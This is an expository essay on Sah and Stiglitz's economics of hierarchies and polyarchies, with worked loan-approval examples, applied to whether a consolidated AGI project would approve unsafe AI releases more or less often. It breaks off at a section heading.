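# Hierarchies, polyarchies and decision errors in organizations, and what they imply for a single AGI project

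## Approval structures and the two kinds of mistake

In the economics of organizations, an approval structure is the arrangement of people or offices that decide whether a project goes ahead. A bank has one for loans, a government has one for new medicines, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have one for releasing new models. In the mid-1980s two economists, Raaj Sah of Yale and Joseph Stiglitz of Princeton, began studying how these structures perform when the people in them make mistakes. They compared organizations that require several approvals in a row with ones in which several units may each decide alone. Their results bear on whether an unsafe AI model would be more or less likely to win approval if several developers became one.

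The question matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it separately. A consolidated AGI project would be one organization, within one country or bloc of countries, that has taken over the frontier development previously done by several.

### False approval and false rejection

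Suppose a bakery asks a bank for a loan. If the bank lends even though the bakery is unlikely to repay, it has made a false approval. If it refuses even though the bakery was likely to repay with interest, it has made a false rejection. Some writers call these commission errors and omission errors. For an AI developer, a false approval is releasing an unsafe model, and a false rejection is holding back a model that would have been safe and useful. In both settings, "good" and "bad" describe what a project is worth on average, before luck intervenes, so a good loan is still good if a flood stops the bakery from repaying.

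Much of the literature calls the two mistakes Type I and Type II errors, but writers differ on which is which, and this causes confusion. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) use "Type I" for rejecting a good project and "Type II" for approving a bad one. In statistics, a Type I error is the rejection of a true hypothesis, so the numbering depends on the starting hypothesis. Sah and Stiglitz in effect presume that the project is good. A statistician testing a drug usually presumes that it does nothing, so approving a useless drug is the Type I error. Other writers on organizations follow the statistician's convention.

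The two mistakes also differ in how easy they are to detect. A bank's accounts show which of its loans went bad, but as Sah (1991) observes in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, an organization has no information of its own about how the projects it rejected would have performed. Another organization may take up the same idea, but often in a modified form or years later, when circumstances have changed. Sah's examples of false rejection are ones that a later approval exposed. When photocopying became feasible, almost all the major office equipment companies failed to see an attractive market for it, and Xerox was the exception. Two economics journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's paper on option pricing, later a classic of finance, before one of them changed its mind. Such cases show that organizations sometimes reject very valuable ideas, but not how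 often, since nobody hears of a good idea that every reviewer refused.

### Reviewers, hierarchies, polyarchies and committees

A reviewer is any person, office, firm or AI model that approves or rejects projects. Sah and Stiglitz call a reviewer a "screen", and in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985) they suggest picturing it as a black box that flashes a light when it judges a project good. They describe each reviewer by a screening function, the probability that the reviewer approves a project given its true value. A perfect reviewer would approve every good project and no bad ones, while one who tossed a coin would approve both kinds equally often. Real reviewers fall somewhere between, and the models assume only that a reviewer is more likely to approve a good project than a bad one.

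Each reviewer also has a threshold for how good a project must look before they approve it. A loan officer who raises the threshold will make fewer false approvals and more false rejections. How much each kind of mistake matters depends on the share of good projects, meaning submitted projects that would be worth approving if everyone knew their true value. A bank that receives mostly hopeless applications gains more from a high threshold than a bank whose applicants are nearly all sound.

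Reviewers can stand in several relations to each other, and three of these have names.

In a hierarchy, a project proceeds only if every reviewer in a sequence approves it. The bakery's application goes to a loan officer and, if the officer approves it, to a credit manager, who must also approve it.

In a polyarchy, a project proceeds if any one of several independent reviewers approves it. A town with two competing banks is a polyarchy for a bakery seeking a loan, because if the first bank refuses, the bakery can try the second.

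A committee approves a project if at least k of its n members vote for it, which economists write as a k-of-n rule. For example, a five-member committee might require three votes.

Hierarchies and polyarchies can both be treated as special cases of a committee. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a hierarchy has the same acceptance rule as a committee that requires unanimity, and a polyarchy has the same rule as a committee that requires only one vote. But the amount of reviewing differs, because every member of a committee reviews every project, while the upper levels of a hierarchy review only the projects that the lower levels have passed, and a polyarchy stops reviewing a project once someone approves it.

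The central result, stated in Stiglitz's *Incentives, Information, and Organizational Design* (1989), is that hierarchies reject more good projects and accept fewer bad ones than polyarchies do, if individual reviewers make the same mistakes at the same rates in both structures. Which structure is better also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and how many good projects there are.

In Sah and Stiglitz's models, a hierarchy is a chain of required approvals, not a chain of command as in ordinary speech. A company with ten levels of management has only one reviewer for product approvals if its chief executive approves every product alone. A safety board with no subordinates adds a level to the approval hierarchy if nothing can proceed without its consent.

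Vetoes also cause confusion, because they make power look dispersed. Sah and Stiglitz consider a structure in which a project goes ahead unless at least one unit objects. Since every unit must let a project pass, this structure accepts exactly the projects that a hierarchy of the same reviewers would accept. When reviewers disagree, an organization is a polyarchy if one yes is enough to accept the project, and a hierarchy if one no is enough to reject it.

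"Polyarchy" is better known from political science, where Robert Dahl used it for modern representative democracy, with competitive elections and broad rights to take part. Sah and Stiglitz's term does not imply democracy, and they explicitly set aside the claim that decentralized economies and democratic politics go together. Two state-owned banks in a dictatorship would form a polyarchy in their sense if either could grant a loan without the other.

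### From economic systems to relay circuits

The research began as a contribution to an old argument about capitalism and socialism. According to the Lange-Lerner-Taylor theorem, a competitive market economy and a decentralized socialist economy that uses prices are equivalent. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, a short article from 1985 in which Sah and Stiglitz set out their programme, objected that the theorem rested on models that left out the most important differences between the two systems. In the conventional theory, a manager looks up the right technique in a book of blueprints. Nobody has to spend resources gathering information, and nobody makes a mistake. Sah and Stiglitz wanted to study an organization's "architecture", by which they meant who gathers information, who passes what to whom, and who decides.

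In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (*American Economic Review*, 1986), Sah and Stiglitz used polyarchy as a stylized market economy and hierarchy as a stylized bureaucratic one. If one firm in a market rejects a profitable product idea, another may still accept it, but if a single bureau makes these decisions and rejects the idea, it goes unused. Unprofitable ideas get more chances in a market too. Sah and Stiglitz also meant the analysis to apply inside large companies and to the rules public bodies use to choose projects.

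The mathematics had a precedent in electrical engineering. A relay is a switch operated by an electric current, and Shannon (1938) had worked out an algebra for circuits with relay contacts in series or in parallel. Current flows through a series circuit only if every contact closes, while a parallel circuit needs just one closed contact. A relay can fail by staying open when it should close, which corresponds to a false rejection, or by closing when it should stay open, which corresponds to a false approval. Adding a relay in series makes an unwanted current less likely to get through but a wanted current more likely to be blocked. Adding one in parallel does the reverse. Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy places reviewers in series, and their polyarchy places them in parallel.

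Engineers had already asked how far such arrangements could go. Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, proved that enough poor relays, properly connected, can make a circuit as reliable as desired. The mathematician John von Neumann studied the same problem for computing machines. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, explains that repeating a calculation many times and taking a majority vote is not enough, because unreliable components would have to take the vote too. Von Neumann found ways around this difficulty, but they required many extra components. In one of his examples, the components err once in 200 operations, and a redundancy of 60,000 to one reduces the error probability to about one in 10²⁰.

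The economists Sah and Stiglitz proved a similar theorem for organizations. Enough reviewers in the right arrangement can reach perfect decisions, however fallible each reviewer is, provided that each does better than chance. In 1985 they named cost as the only obstacle, but by 1991 Sah was more doubtful. He noted that the engineering theorem needs an infinite number of components, which would cost an infinite amount. He added that organizations have a problem relays do not, because people have to communicate. They leave things out, alter messages in passing them on, and shift their opinions towards the group's. More reviewers may therefore fail to produce perfect decisions even if they work for free.

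The theorem also requires mistakes to be independent, which is where the analogy with relays is weakest. Reviewers' errors are often correlated, meaning that several reviewers tend to misjudge the same projects. Two credit managers who rely on the same faulty forecast will misjudge the same bakeries, so the second manager's approval adds little protection.

### Error without bad motives

Economists usually explain bad decisions in organizations by incentives. For example, a loan officer who earns a bonus for each loan stops looking closely at applications. Sah and Stiglitz left incentives aside because a large literature already covered them, and because they believed that people would still make mistakes even if everyone had the right motives.

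Sah's simplest argument is that self-employed people also make mistakes, even though they have no employer to deceive and bear the full consequences of their bad decisions, so poor incentives inside organizations cannot be the whole cause of error. Sah traces the remaining errors to limited time and ability. People can extract only part of what is relevant from the available data, a decision that takes longer may come too late to be useful, and people have biases they are unaware of. He mentions that Robert Solow and George Stigler, two extraordinarily able economists, could look at the same evidence on a narrow question and reach different opinions. He argues that beyond a moderate level, more motivation may do little to reduce such errors.

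Stiglitz adds that information goes out of date while people collect it, and that no one can pass on everything they know. The second point explains why reviewers in the models can send each other only a yes or a no. If two reviewers could pool everything they knew, they could form one joint judgment, and how they were arranged would hardly matter. The yes-or-no assumption is an extreme case, as its authors acknowledge. A real credit manager reads the loan officer's memo as well as the verdict.

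The approach also assumes that all reviewers want the same thing and differ only in judgment, whereas voting theory deals with people who want different things. This assumption helps isolate the effect of structure, since one can rearrange the same reviewers and see what changes. However, the basic models do not represent the pressure that a company may put on all of its reviewers at once if it earns money from each release.

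### How many organizations, and how many approvals in each

When people discuss merging AI developers, they can easily confuse how many organizations may go ahead independently with how many internal approvals each one requires before going ahead.

Most economies combine both features, with large firms competing as a polyarchy and each firm organized internally as something like a hierarchy. Sah and Stiglitz call this a "polyarchy of hierarchies" and treat the number of units and the number of layers within each unit as separate quantities. With reviewers of fixed quality, adding a unit makes every project, good or bad, more likely to go ahead somewhere, while adding a layer to each unit makes it less likely. By choosing both numbers well, an organization can accept more good projects and fewer bad ones than a single reviewer would.

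A merger reduces the number of organizations that could approve a dangerous kind of model, but it may or may not change the number of approvals each release needs. Suppose that five AI developers each require three internal approvals before a release. If they merge and keep this rule, only one organization could approve such a model, and it would still need three approvals. If the merged project lets its director decide alone, a release needs only one approval, and whether false approvals become rarer depends on the error rates. If the project keeps the three approvals and also needs a government office's consent, a release needs four. All three cases count as "one AGI project", so a claim about consolidation is incomplete unless it specifies the approvals a release needs.

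Even the theory's founders sometimes conflated having only one reviewer with requiring approval from several. Sah gives an industry with only one company, or a profession with only one journal, as an example of a highly hierarchical structure. A lone company removes the second chance that a rival would have given a rejected project, but it does not by itself require a second approval. In the formal models, the hierarchy always has at least as many reviewers as the polyarchy it is compared with. If two reviewers can each approve a project alone, removing one of them reduces false approvals and increases false rejections, but by less than requiring both to approve.

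The distinction would not matter if a single organization could always imitate several by setting up rival teams and letting each act on its own judgment. Sah and Stiglitz note that some economists define a hierarchy as a body free to adopt any internal form. This makes it superior to every fixed form by definition, so the definition does not help in choosing a form. Sah and Stiglitz also doubt that the imitation would be faithful. In their account, leaders who have the right to intervene become obliged to do so when something seems wrong, and they must then gather the information that intervention requires. The teams are independent only if the leaders have firmly committed to stay out. For rival teams within a consolidated AGI project to be equivalent to separate developers, the director would have to make this commitment and let a team release a model that the director believed to be unsafe.

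## The basic model of two reviewers in series or in parallel

Sah and Stiglitz's 1986 model has two reviewers and one pool of projects. The reviewers are a lower and a higher bureau in the hierarchy, and two firms in the polyarchy. In the polyarchy, each project arrives at one of the firms at random and goes to the other only if the first refuses it.

Suppose each reviewer approves a certain project with probability p. In the hierarchy, the project goes ahead only if the lower bureau approves it and the higher bureau then approves it too, which happens with probability p². In the polyarchy, the project goes ahead if the first firm to see it accepts it, with probability p, or if that firm refuses it and the other firm then accepts it, with probability (1 − p)p. The total is p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p).

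The gap between the two structures is therefore

p(2 − p) − p² = 2p(1 − p).

This is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so the polyarchy is more likely than the hierarchy to accept any project that a reviewer might accept or reject. The derivation doesn't use the project's value, so the result holds for both good and bad projects. Sah and Stiglitz note that it holds however one separates the two.

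For example, a loan officer might approve 80% of good applications and 30% of bad ones. Two such officers in a hierarchy would approve 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of the good applications and 9% (0.3 × 0.3) of the bad ones. In a polyarchy, they would approve 96% (0.8 × 1.2) of the good applications and 51% (0.3 × 1.7) of the bad ones.

| Arrangement | Good applications approved | Good applications rejected (false rejections) | Bad applications approved (false approvals) |
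|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| Hierarchy of two | 64% | 36% | 9% |
| Polyarchy of two | 96% | 4% | 51% |

With only one reviewer, both structures would accept whatever that reviewer accepts. Adding a second firm to the polyarchy can only increase the number of accepted projects, while adding a higher bureau to the hierarchy can only reduce it. The two changes are equally large, since p² and p(2 − p) are equally far from p. In the example, the second reviewer raises or lowers the approval rate by 16 percentage points for good applications and 21 points for bad ones. If a town has two such banks and one closes, the chance that a bad application is approved falls from 51% to 30%. To bring it down to 9%, the remaining bank would also have to require a second approval.

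The model also works when the two reviewers differ. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (Csaszar and Eklund, 2026), a recent restatement, gives the formulas. If A approves a project with probability a and B approves it with probability b, a hierarchy, which needs both approvals, approves it with probability ab, and a polyarchy, which needs only one, approves it with probability a + b − ab. Suppose the officer who approves 80% of good applications and 30% of bad ones is joined by a more lenient colleague, who approves 90% and 50%. As a hierarchy they approve 72% of good applications and 15% of bad ones, and as a polyarchy they approve 98% and 65%.

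The gap 2p(1 − p) is widest when p is one half. If two reviewers each approve a project half the time, a hierarchy approves it 25% of the time and a polyarchy approves it 75% of the time. The gap closes as p approaches 0 or 1, so two perfect reviewers would make the same decisions in either structure. Structure therefore matters most for projects that reviewers find hard to judge.

### Which structure earns more

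Suppose 100 good and 100 bad loan applications come in, and each officer approves 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. The hierarchy makes 73 loans, of which 88% are good, while the polyarchy makes 147, of which 65% are good. But the hierarchy also turns away 36 good applicants, and whether its stricter screening is worthwhile depends on how much a good loan earns and how much a bad one loses.

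Let α be the share of good projects, G the gain from a good one and L the loss from a bad one. Write p₁ for the probability that a reviewer approves a good project and p₂ for the probability that the reviewer approves a bad one. The expected profit per submitted project is then

hierarchy: αGp₁² − (1 − α)Lp₂²

polyarchy: αGp₁(2 − p₁) − (1 − α)Lp₂(2 − p₂)

and the polyarchy's profit exceeds the hierarchy's by

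2[αGp₁(1 − p₁) − (1 − α)Lp₂(1 − p₂)].

The polyarchy is better when this expression is positive, and the hierarchy is better when it is negative. Suppose that a good loan earns $1,000 and a bad one loses $1,000. On the 200 applications above, the hierarchy earns $64,000 on good loans and loses $9,000 on bad ones, for a profit of $55,000. The polyarchy earns $96,000 and loses $51,000, for a profit of $45,000. A single officer would make a profit of $50,000.

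Some writers assign a penalty to each kind of mistake instead of a value to each project. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) does this for AI systems that vote on proposals, such as merging a piece of code, with one penalty for a false approval and another for a false rejection. This does not affect the choice between a hierarchy and a polyarchy. The penalty for a false approval replaces L, and the penalty for a false rejection, which is the gain the organization forgoes, replaces G.

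### Projects on which the reviewers disagree

Sah and Stiglitz explain the profit condition by imagining that both reviewers examine every project. The organization should accept a project if both approve it and reject it if both refuse, since otherwise there would be no reason to consult them. The hard cases are projects on which the reviewers disagree. The two structures differ only on these projects, which a polyarchy accepts and a hierarchy rejects.

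The first reviewer approves and the second refuses with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely, so the reviewers split with probability 2p(1 − p). This equals the difference between the polyarchy's and the hierarchy's approval probabilities. In the example, the officers disagree on 32% of good applications and 42% of bad ones, which is 32 good and 42 bad applications out of 200. Lending to all 74 would earn $32,000 and lose $42,000. The polyarchy approves these applications and the hierarchy refuses them, so the hierarchy does better by $10,000.

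The better structure therefore depends on whether projects that divide the reviewers are worth accepting on average. This also determines which projects should get a second review. If a bank would lend even when its two officers disagree, it gains nothing from a second opinion on an application that one officer has approved, because a refusal would not change the outcome. It should re-examine its refusals instead, as a polyarchy does. A bank that would not lend when its officers disagree should re-examine its approvals, as a hierarchy does.

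The two structures therefore spend their reviewing time on different projects. By the formulas in Sah and Stiglitz's 1988 paper, a project receives on average 1 + p reviews in a two-level hierarchy and 2 − p in a two-unit polyarchy. With 100 good and 100 bad applications, the hierarchy carries out 310 reviews and the polyarchy 290. If only 20 of the 200 applications are good, the hierarchy carries out 270 reviews, while the polyarchy carries out 330 because most applications fail at the first firm and go on to the second. The profit formulas above do not account for this difference in the number of reviews.

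### Where the boundary lies

When good and bad projects are equally common and the gain equals the loss, α, G and L drop out of the comparison. The polyarchy is then better if p₁(1 − p₁) is greater than p₂(1 − p₂). The difference between these two quantities is

(p₁ − p₂)(1 − p₁ − p₂),

and since a reviewer is likelier to approve a good project than a bad one, the first bracket is positive. The result depends on the second bracket, which is positive when 1 − p₁ is greater than p₂. But 1 − p₁ is the probability of rejecting a good project, and p₂ is the probability of accepting a bad one. So the polyarchy wins exactly when a reviewer is likelier to reject a good project than to accept a bad one. The 80%/30% officer rejects 20% of good applications and accepts 30% of bad ones, and so belongs in a hierarchy.

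A stricter officer, who approves 60% of good applications and 10% of bad ones, makes the same $50,000 on the 200 applications as the lenient officer when working alone. Two strict officers in a hierarchy approve 36% of the good applications and 1% of the bad, for a profit of $35,000, while in a polyarchy they approve 84% and 19%, for $65,000. They therefore do better in a polyarchy, unlike two lenient officers, who do better in a hierarchy.

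The reason is that their verdicts carry different weight. A strict officer is six times as likely to approve a good application as a bad one, but only 2.25 times as likely to refuse a bad application as a good one. The approval is therefore stronger evidence than the refusal, and it should prevail when two strict officers disagree. An 80%/30% officer is 2.7 times as likely to approve a good application as a bad one, but 3.5 times as likely to refuse a bad application as a good one, so the refusal should prevail when two of these officers disagree.

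Unequal shares and unequal stakes shift this boundary. Sah and Stiglitz's 1988 paper combines them in one number,

β = (1 − α)L / (αG),

which compares the total expected loss from bad projects with the total expected gain from good ones if the organization accepted everything. When β is 1, a project picked at random breaks even on average. Fewer good projects or a larger loss raises β, and the polyarchy is better only if p₁(1 − p₁) divided by p₂(1 − p₂) exceeds β. For the 80%/30% officer this ratio is 0.16/0.21, or about 0.76, and for the strict officer it is about 2.7. With equal stakes, two lenient officers should work as a polyarchy only if more than 57% of applications are good, whereas two strict officers should do so as long as more than 27% are good.

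If nearly all projects are good, the organization does better to accept everything than to use either structure, and if nearly all are bad, it does better to reject everything. The table applies the model to two 80%/30% reviewers, ignoring the cost of their time. Each cell shows what share of projects must be good for that policy to be the most profitable.

| Loss from a bad project | Accept nothing | Hierarchy | Polyarchy | Accept everything |
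|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gain from a good one | below 12% | 12% to 57% | 57% to 92% | above 92% |
| Twice the gain | below 22% | 22% to 72% | 72% to 96% | above 96% |
| Ten times the gain | below 58% | 58% to 93% | 93% to 99% | above 99% |

If a bad project loses ten times what a good one earns, two such reviewers should form a polyarchy only if at least 93% of the projects they review are good.

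The best structure depends on the relative costs of the two mistakes, how often the reviewers make each one, and how many good projects come in. Summaries of this literature often mention only part of this condition. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), for instance, which proposes a way of combining human and machine decisions, explains the best choice by the relative costs of the two mistakes in a particular setting. But the lenient and the strict officers need different structures even with the same costs and applicants.

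In an early 1984 version of the paper, Sah and Stiglitz wrote that common experience suggests unprofitable ideas are plentiful and profitable ones scarce. With fixed reviewers, this favours the hierarchy unless the reviewers are strict and discriminating.

The rule that worse projects favour a hierarchy also does not always hold. In a model with only two kinds of project, the bad ones can lose more while the reviewers' error rates stay the same. If projects can take any value, a worse project is usually easier to recognize as well. Suppose that bad applications now lose ten times as much but look so poor that an officer approves only 1% of them. Two officers then disagree about roughly 2% of bad applications instead of 42%, so the expected loss from these disagreements falls by about half. A hierarchy's second reviewer is most useful against bad projects that look plausible. Sah and Stiglitz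 found that for a general pool of projects, a decline in quality can favour either structure. They also found that if the chance of approval rises in a straight line with a project's value, a longer tail of very large losses favours the polyarchy, provided the average and the spread of project values stay the same.

### Approving and vetoing

So far a project has needed approval to go ahead. Under a veto rule it goes ahead unless someone stops it. If one objection is enough, the structure accepts the same projects as a hierarchy. The first unit vetoes a project with probability 1 − p. If it does not, the second unit vetoes the project with probability 1 − p. The total probability of rejection is 1 − p + p(1 − p), or 1 − p², so the project proceeds with probability p², as in a hierarchy. In the loan example, the first officer vetoes 70% of bad applications and the second vetoes another 21%,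 so 9% get through.

If a project proceeds unless both units veto it, it is rejected with probability (1 − p)² and goes ahead with probability p(2 − p), as in a polyarchy. Sah and Stiglitz name these structures after how the units are arranged, so their "veto polyarchy" is equivalent to an ordinary hierarchy and their "veto hierarchy" to an ordinary polyarchy.

The equivalence holds only if coordination costs nothing. In an ordinary polyarchy, a unit that rejects a project does not have to tell anyone. If a single veto can stop a project, each unit has to tell the others what it has rejected, and if stopping a project takes two vetoes, the lower unit must report its vetoes to the higher one. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that an ordinary polyarchy may have an advantage over the other forms where such communication is expensive.

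The equivalence also requires every reviewer to give a verdict on every project that reaches them. Suppose the second officer is overworked and never gets to one application in ten. If the bank requires both officers' approval, these applications fail, and the share of bad applications that succeed falls from 9% to about 8%. If the bank lends unless an officer objects, the first officer alone decides these applications, and the share instead rises to about 11%.

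### What the model assumes

The calculations assume that the reviewers are identical and make their mistakes independently, that their approval rates stay fixed, that no unit reviews a project twice, and that no project affects the value of another. Not every conclusion depends on all of them.

A hierarchy can never accept more projects than a polyarchy of reviewers who would give the same verdicts, because any project that both reviewers approve is one that at least one of them approves. This is true even if the reviewers differ in ability or share the same blind spots. The independence of their verdicts affects the size of the gap. If the second loan officer always repeated the first one's verdict, both structures would approve 80% of good applications and 30% of bad ones, the same as the first officer alone. Partly shared errors narrow the gap without closing it.

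The limit of one review per unit prevents applicants from improving their chances by resubmitting. If a loan officer judged a failing bakery's application afresh each time and had a 30% chance of approving it, five attempts would give the owner an 83% chance of a loan.

Sah and Stiglitz also assume that an organization can take on as many projects as it approves and that the profit from each does not depend on the others. If two banks each finance a bakery on the same street, both loans may turn out badly even though either would have been good on its own. Sah and Stiglitz acknowledge in their 1985 article that one organization's decisions can change the value of another's projects, and that such effects may strengthen the case for a hierarchy.

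The comparison assumes that both structures receive the same pool of projects, although the structure may influence what people submit. An inventor whose idea needs two approvals is less likely to see it accepted. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a hierarchy would therefore have to pay more for each accepted project to draw the same effort from inventors.

The most consequential assumption is that approval rates are fixed. Sah and Stiglitz defend it for one case in their 1988 paper. Suppose each reviewer receives only a signal, "looks good" or "looks bad", and either follows it or does the opposite. If good projects look good at least half the time and bad projects look good at most half the time, following the signal is best whatever the other reviewers do and however many approvals the organization requires. The 80%/30% officers meet this condition, so if they had only such a signal, moving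 them from a hierarchy to a polyarchy would not change how they judge.

Most reviewers have more detailed information and can adjust their thresholds for approval, so Sah and Stiglitz warn that it is risky to change one quantity at a time, as the boundary calculations do. If most of the projects in a polyarchy were bad, they would expect its reviewers to raise their thresholds, which might improve the polyarchy's performance relative to a hierarchy's.

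## What changes when reviewers adjust their standards

The calculations so far kept each reviewer's approval rates fixed. In the second half of *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose how strict to be, knowing which structure they work in. They found that reviewers in a polyarchy choose stricter thresholds than reviewers in a hierarchy. The difference can be large enough that the hierarchy approves more bad projects than the polyarchy does.

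### Choosing a threshold

In this version of the model, each reviewer sees an estimate of what a project is worth. The estimate is the project's true value x plus a random error, which averages zero and is independent across projects and reviewers. The reviewer approves the project if the estimate exceeds a threshold R, so the probability of approval is the probability that the error exceeds R − x:

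p(x, R) = 1 − L(R − x),

where L(e) is the probability that the error is no larger than e.

In the loan example, where a good loan earns $1,000 and a bad one loses $1,000, suppose an officer's estimate of a loan's profit can be off by up to $2,000 in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. If the officer sets the threshold at −$200, and so approves some loans that look slightly unprofitable, 80% of good applications and 30% of bad ones pass. With a threshold of $600, 60% of good applications and 10% of bad ones pass. The lenient and strict officers of the previous section could therefore be the same person using different thresholds.

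A single threshold is not always the best rule. Sah and Stiglitz note that if estimates of bad projects are much noisier than estimates of good ones, a very high estimate may be more likely to come from a bad project than a moderately high one. A reviewer should then distrust applications that look too good to be true. The rest of their analysis excludes this case.

### Why competing firms are stricter than layers

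A reviewer's best threshold depends on which projects the decision affects. Suppose there are 100 good and 100 bad applications, and officers approve 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones they review. In a polyarchy of two banks, each bank first sees 50 good and 50 bad applications. It also receives the other bank's refusals, which contain 10 good applications and 35 bad ones. As a result, only 41% of the applications that reach each bank are good, compared with half of the original pool.

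The upper layer of a hierarchy receives 80 good applications and 30 bad ones, so 73% of the applications it reviews are good. The lower layer reviews the whole pool, but its approval matters only if the upper layer also approves, and 73% of the applications that the upper layer would approve are good. Both layers can therefore approve projects that look less promising.

The profit formulas express the same idea. If E stands for the average over all projects in the pool, firm i in a polyarchy chooses its threshold to maximize

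½E[x pᵢ(2 − pⱼ)],

while the two layers of a hierarchy choose theirs to maximize

E[x p₁p₂].

The factor 2 − pⱼ gives extra weight to projects that the other firm tends to refuse, while a layer's formula gives extra weight to projects that the other layer tends to approve. Sah and Stiglitz prove that the best threshold is higher for the firms than for the layers if the best thresholds are not at the extremes, both layers have the same best threshold, and the hierarchy's profit has a single peak as the threshold varies.

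A hierarchy is most profitable when each layer applies a moderate threshold, lower than an independent firm's. If both layers were as strict as independent firms, the hierarchy would reject too many good projects.

Sah and Stiglitz mention, as evidence that markets make firms conservative, that companies often require an expected return above 20% before they invest, while their actual average returns are considerably smaller. This is weak support for the theory, because any organization that picks projects using noisy estimates will tend to pick ones it has overestimated, so the gap would appear in a hierarchy as well.

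The firms' greater strictness counteracts the polyarchy's tendency to approve more projects, both good and bad. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that a polyarchy no longer necessarily accepts more good projects, nor does a hierarchy necessarily reject more bad ones. The outcome depends on which effect is larger.

### An example in which the ranking reverses

Sah and Stiglitz solve one case completely, in which good and bad projects have equal and opposite values and all errors within a fixed range are equally likely. The loan officer whose estimates can be wrong by up to $2,000 fits this case, with a ratio of stakes to largest error of 0.5.

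In this example, an officer's estimates of good applications lie between −$1,000 and $3,000, and estimates of bad ones lie between −$3,000 and $1,000. An estimate above $1,000 therefore proves that the application is good, and one below −$1,000 proves that it is bad. An estimate in between is equally likely to come from either kind, so it doesn't help the officer tell them apart. Each officer's estimates are conclusive for half of the applications of each kind.

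This leaves two natural policies. An officer with a threshold of $1,000 approves only applications that the estimate proves are good, so half of the good ones and none of the bad are approved. An officer with a threshold of −$1,000 rejects only applications that the estimate proves are bad, so all of the good ones and half of the bad are approved.

If 30% of applications are good, both banks in a polyarchy choose the strict threshold. A good application fails only if neither bank can prove that it is good, which happens a quarter of the time, so the polyarchy approves 75% of good applications and no bad ones. The hierarchy's best policy is to make one layer strict and the other lenient, because two strict layers would approve only 25% of good applications. The lenient layer refuses nothing that the strict one would approve, so the hierarchy makes the same decisions as a single strict officer,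 approving 50% of good applications and no bad ones.

The table gives the results for this and three other pools, using the formulas in Sah and Stiglitz's appendix. Profits are for 100 applications and leave out the cost of reviewing.

| Share of good applications | Hierarchy: good approved | Hierarchy: bad approved | Hierarchy: profit | Polyarchy: good approved | Polyarchy: bad approved | Polyarchy: profit |
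|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 0% | $15,000 | 75% | 0% | $22,500 |
| 40% | 100% | 25% | $25,000 | 75% | 0% | $30,000 |
| 55% | 100% | 25% | $43,750 | 75% | 0% | $41,250 |
| 70% | 100% | 25% | $62,500 | 100% | 75% | $47,500 |

When 40% or 55% of applications are good, the hierarchy makes more false approvals and the polyarchy makes more false rejections, the reverse of the result with fixed reviewers. This reversal occurs whenever the share of good applications is between one third and about 57%. In this range, both layers of the hierarchy become lenient because each relies on the other to catch bad applications, while the competing banks remain strict. At 70%, the polyarchy again makes more false approvals, because the banks have become lenient too and a bad application has two chances to be approved.

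The polyarchy earns more than the hierarchy when fewer than half of the applications are good, and less when more than half are. When reviewers' standards were fixed, a pool with fewer good projects favoured the hierarchy. Sah and Stiglitz attribute the change to reviewers in both structures raising their thresholds to guard against a bad pool, while only the polyarchy gives rejected projects a second chance. They believed that unprofitable ideas usually outnumber profitable ones, so they took the example to favour the polyarchy.

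We can also see why the boundary lies at one half by supposing that the two officers pool their estimates. They would approve every application that either had proved good and refuse every one that either had proved bad. Neither would have learned anything about the remaining quarter, and they should approve those applications only if more than half of them are good. Two strict banks refuse them and two lenient layers approve them, so officers who pooled their estimates would make the same decisions as the polyarchy when fewer than half are good and the same decisions as the hierarchy when more than half are.

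### How far the reversal extends

In the abstract of their 1984 draft, Sah and Stiglitz claimed that the conditions favouring polyarchy seemed more plausible than those favouring hierarchy, and that this remained true when reviewers set their rules rationally. They dropped this claim from the abstract of the 1985 version. That leaves the general result about thresholds, which does not settle how the structures rank, and a single example, whose ranking depends on several assumptions.

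The assumption that a bad loan loses as much as a good one earns affects only where the boundary lies. If a bad loan lost ten times what a good one earned, and were no easier to recognize, the polyarchy would earn more as long as fewer than 91% of applications were good. The result also requires that banks bear their own losses, because a bank that could leave part of a loss to outsiders would have less reason to be strict.

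The distribution of the errors matters more. The errors in the example are bounded, so a bank can set a threshold that no bad application can pass and still approve half of the good ones. If the errors follow a bell curve, any threshold that lets through good applications also lets through some bad ones, so a second chance helps bad applications as well.

The same profit formulas give different results for bell-shaped errors with the same standard deviation, about $1,150. With 30% good applications, competing banks would still be much stricter, setting their threshold at about $770, while the layers of a hierarchy, if they shared a threshold, would set it at about −$240. But the polyarchy would now approve about 82% of good applications and 12% of bad ones, compared with 74% and 7% for the hierarchy. The hierarchy would earn about $17,600 per 100 applications and the polyarchy about $16,200.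 So in this case, even after thresholds adjust, the polyarchy approves more bad applications, the hierarchy rejects more good ones, and the hierarchy is again the better structure for a poor pool.

In *Project evaluation and organizational form*, Gehrig, Régibeau and Rockett (2000) studied research projects meant to reduce a company's production costs, and let each reviewing unit have its own threshold. They found, contrary to Sah and Stiglitz, that the ranking of hierarchy and polyarchy depends on the curvature of the screening function, which gives the probability of approval for a project of a given value. When all errors are equally likely, the function is a straight line over the range of doubtful cases. When errors follow a bell curve, it rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off.

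Gehrig and colleagues also found that an organization may do best by giving its reviewers different thresholds, and they used this result to derive conditions that guarantee a polyarchy is better. In other cases, neither structure always has lower costs, and the choice depends on conditions in the company's product market and on how far its research comes in large, indivisible pieces.

In the earlier case where 30% of applications were good, the hierarchy did better with one strict layer and one lenient layer than with two strict ones. An organization that requires two approvals therefore should not assume that both reviewers ought to apply the same standard.

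### Independent firms and a common owner

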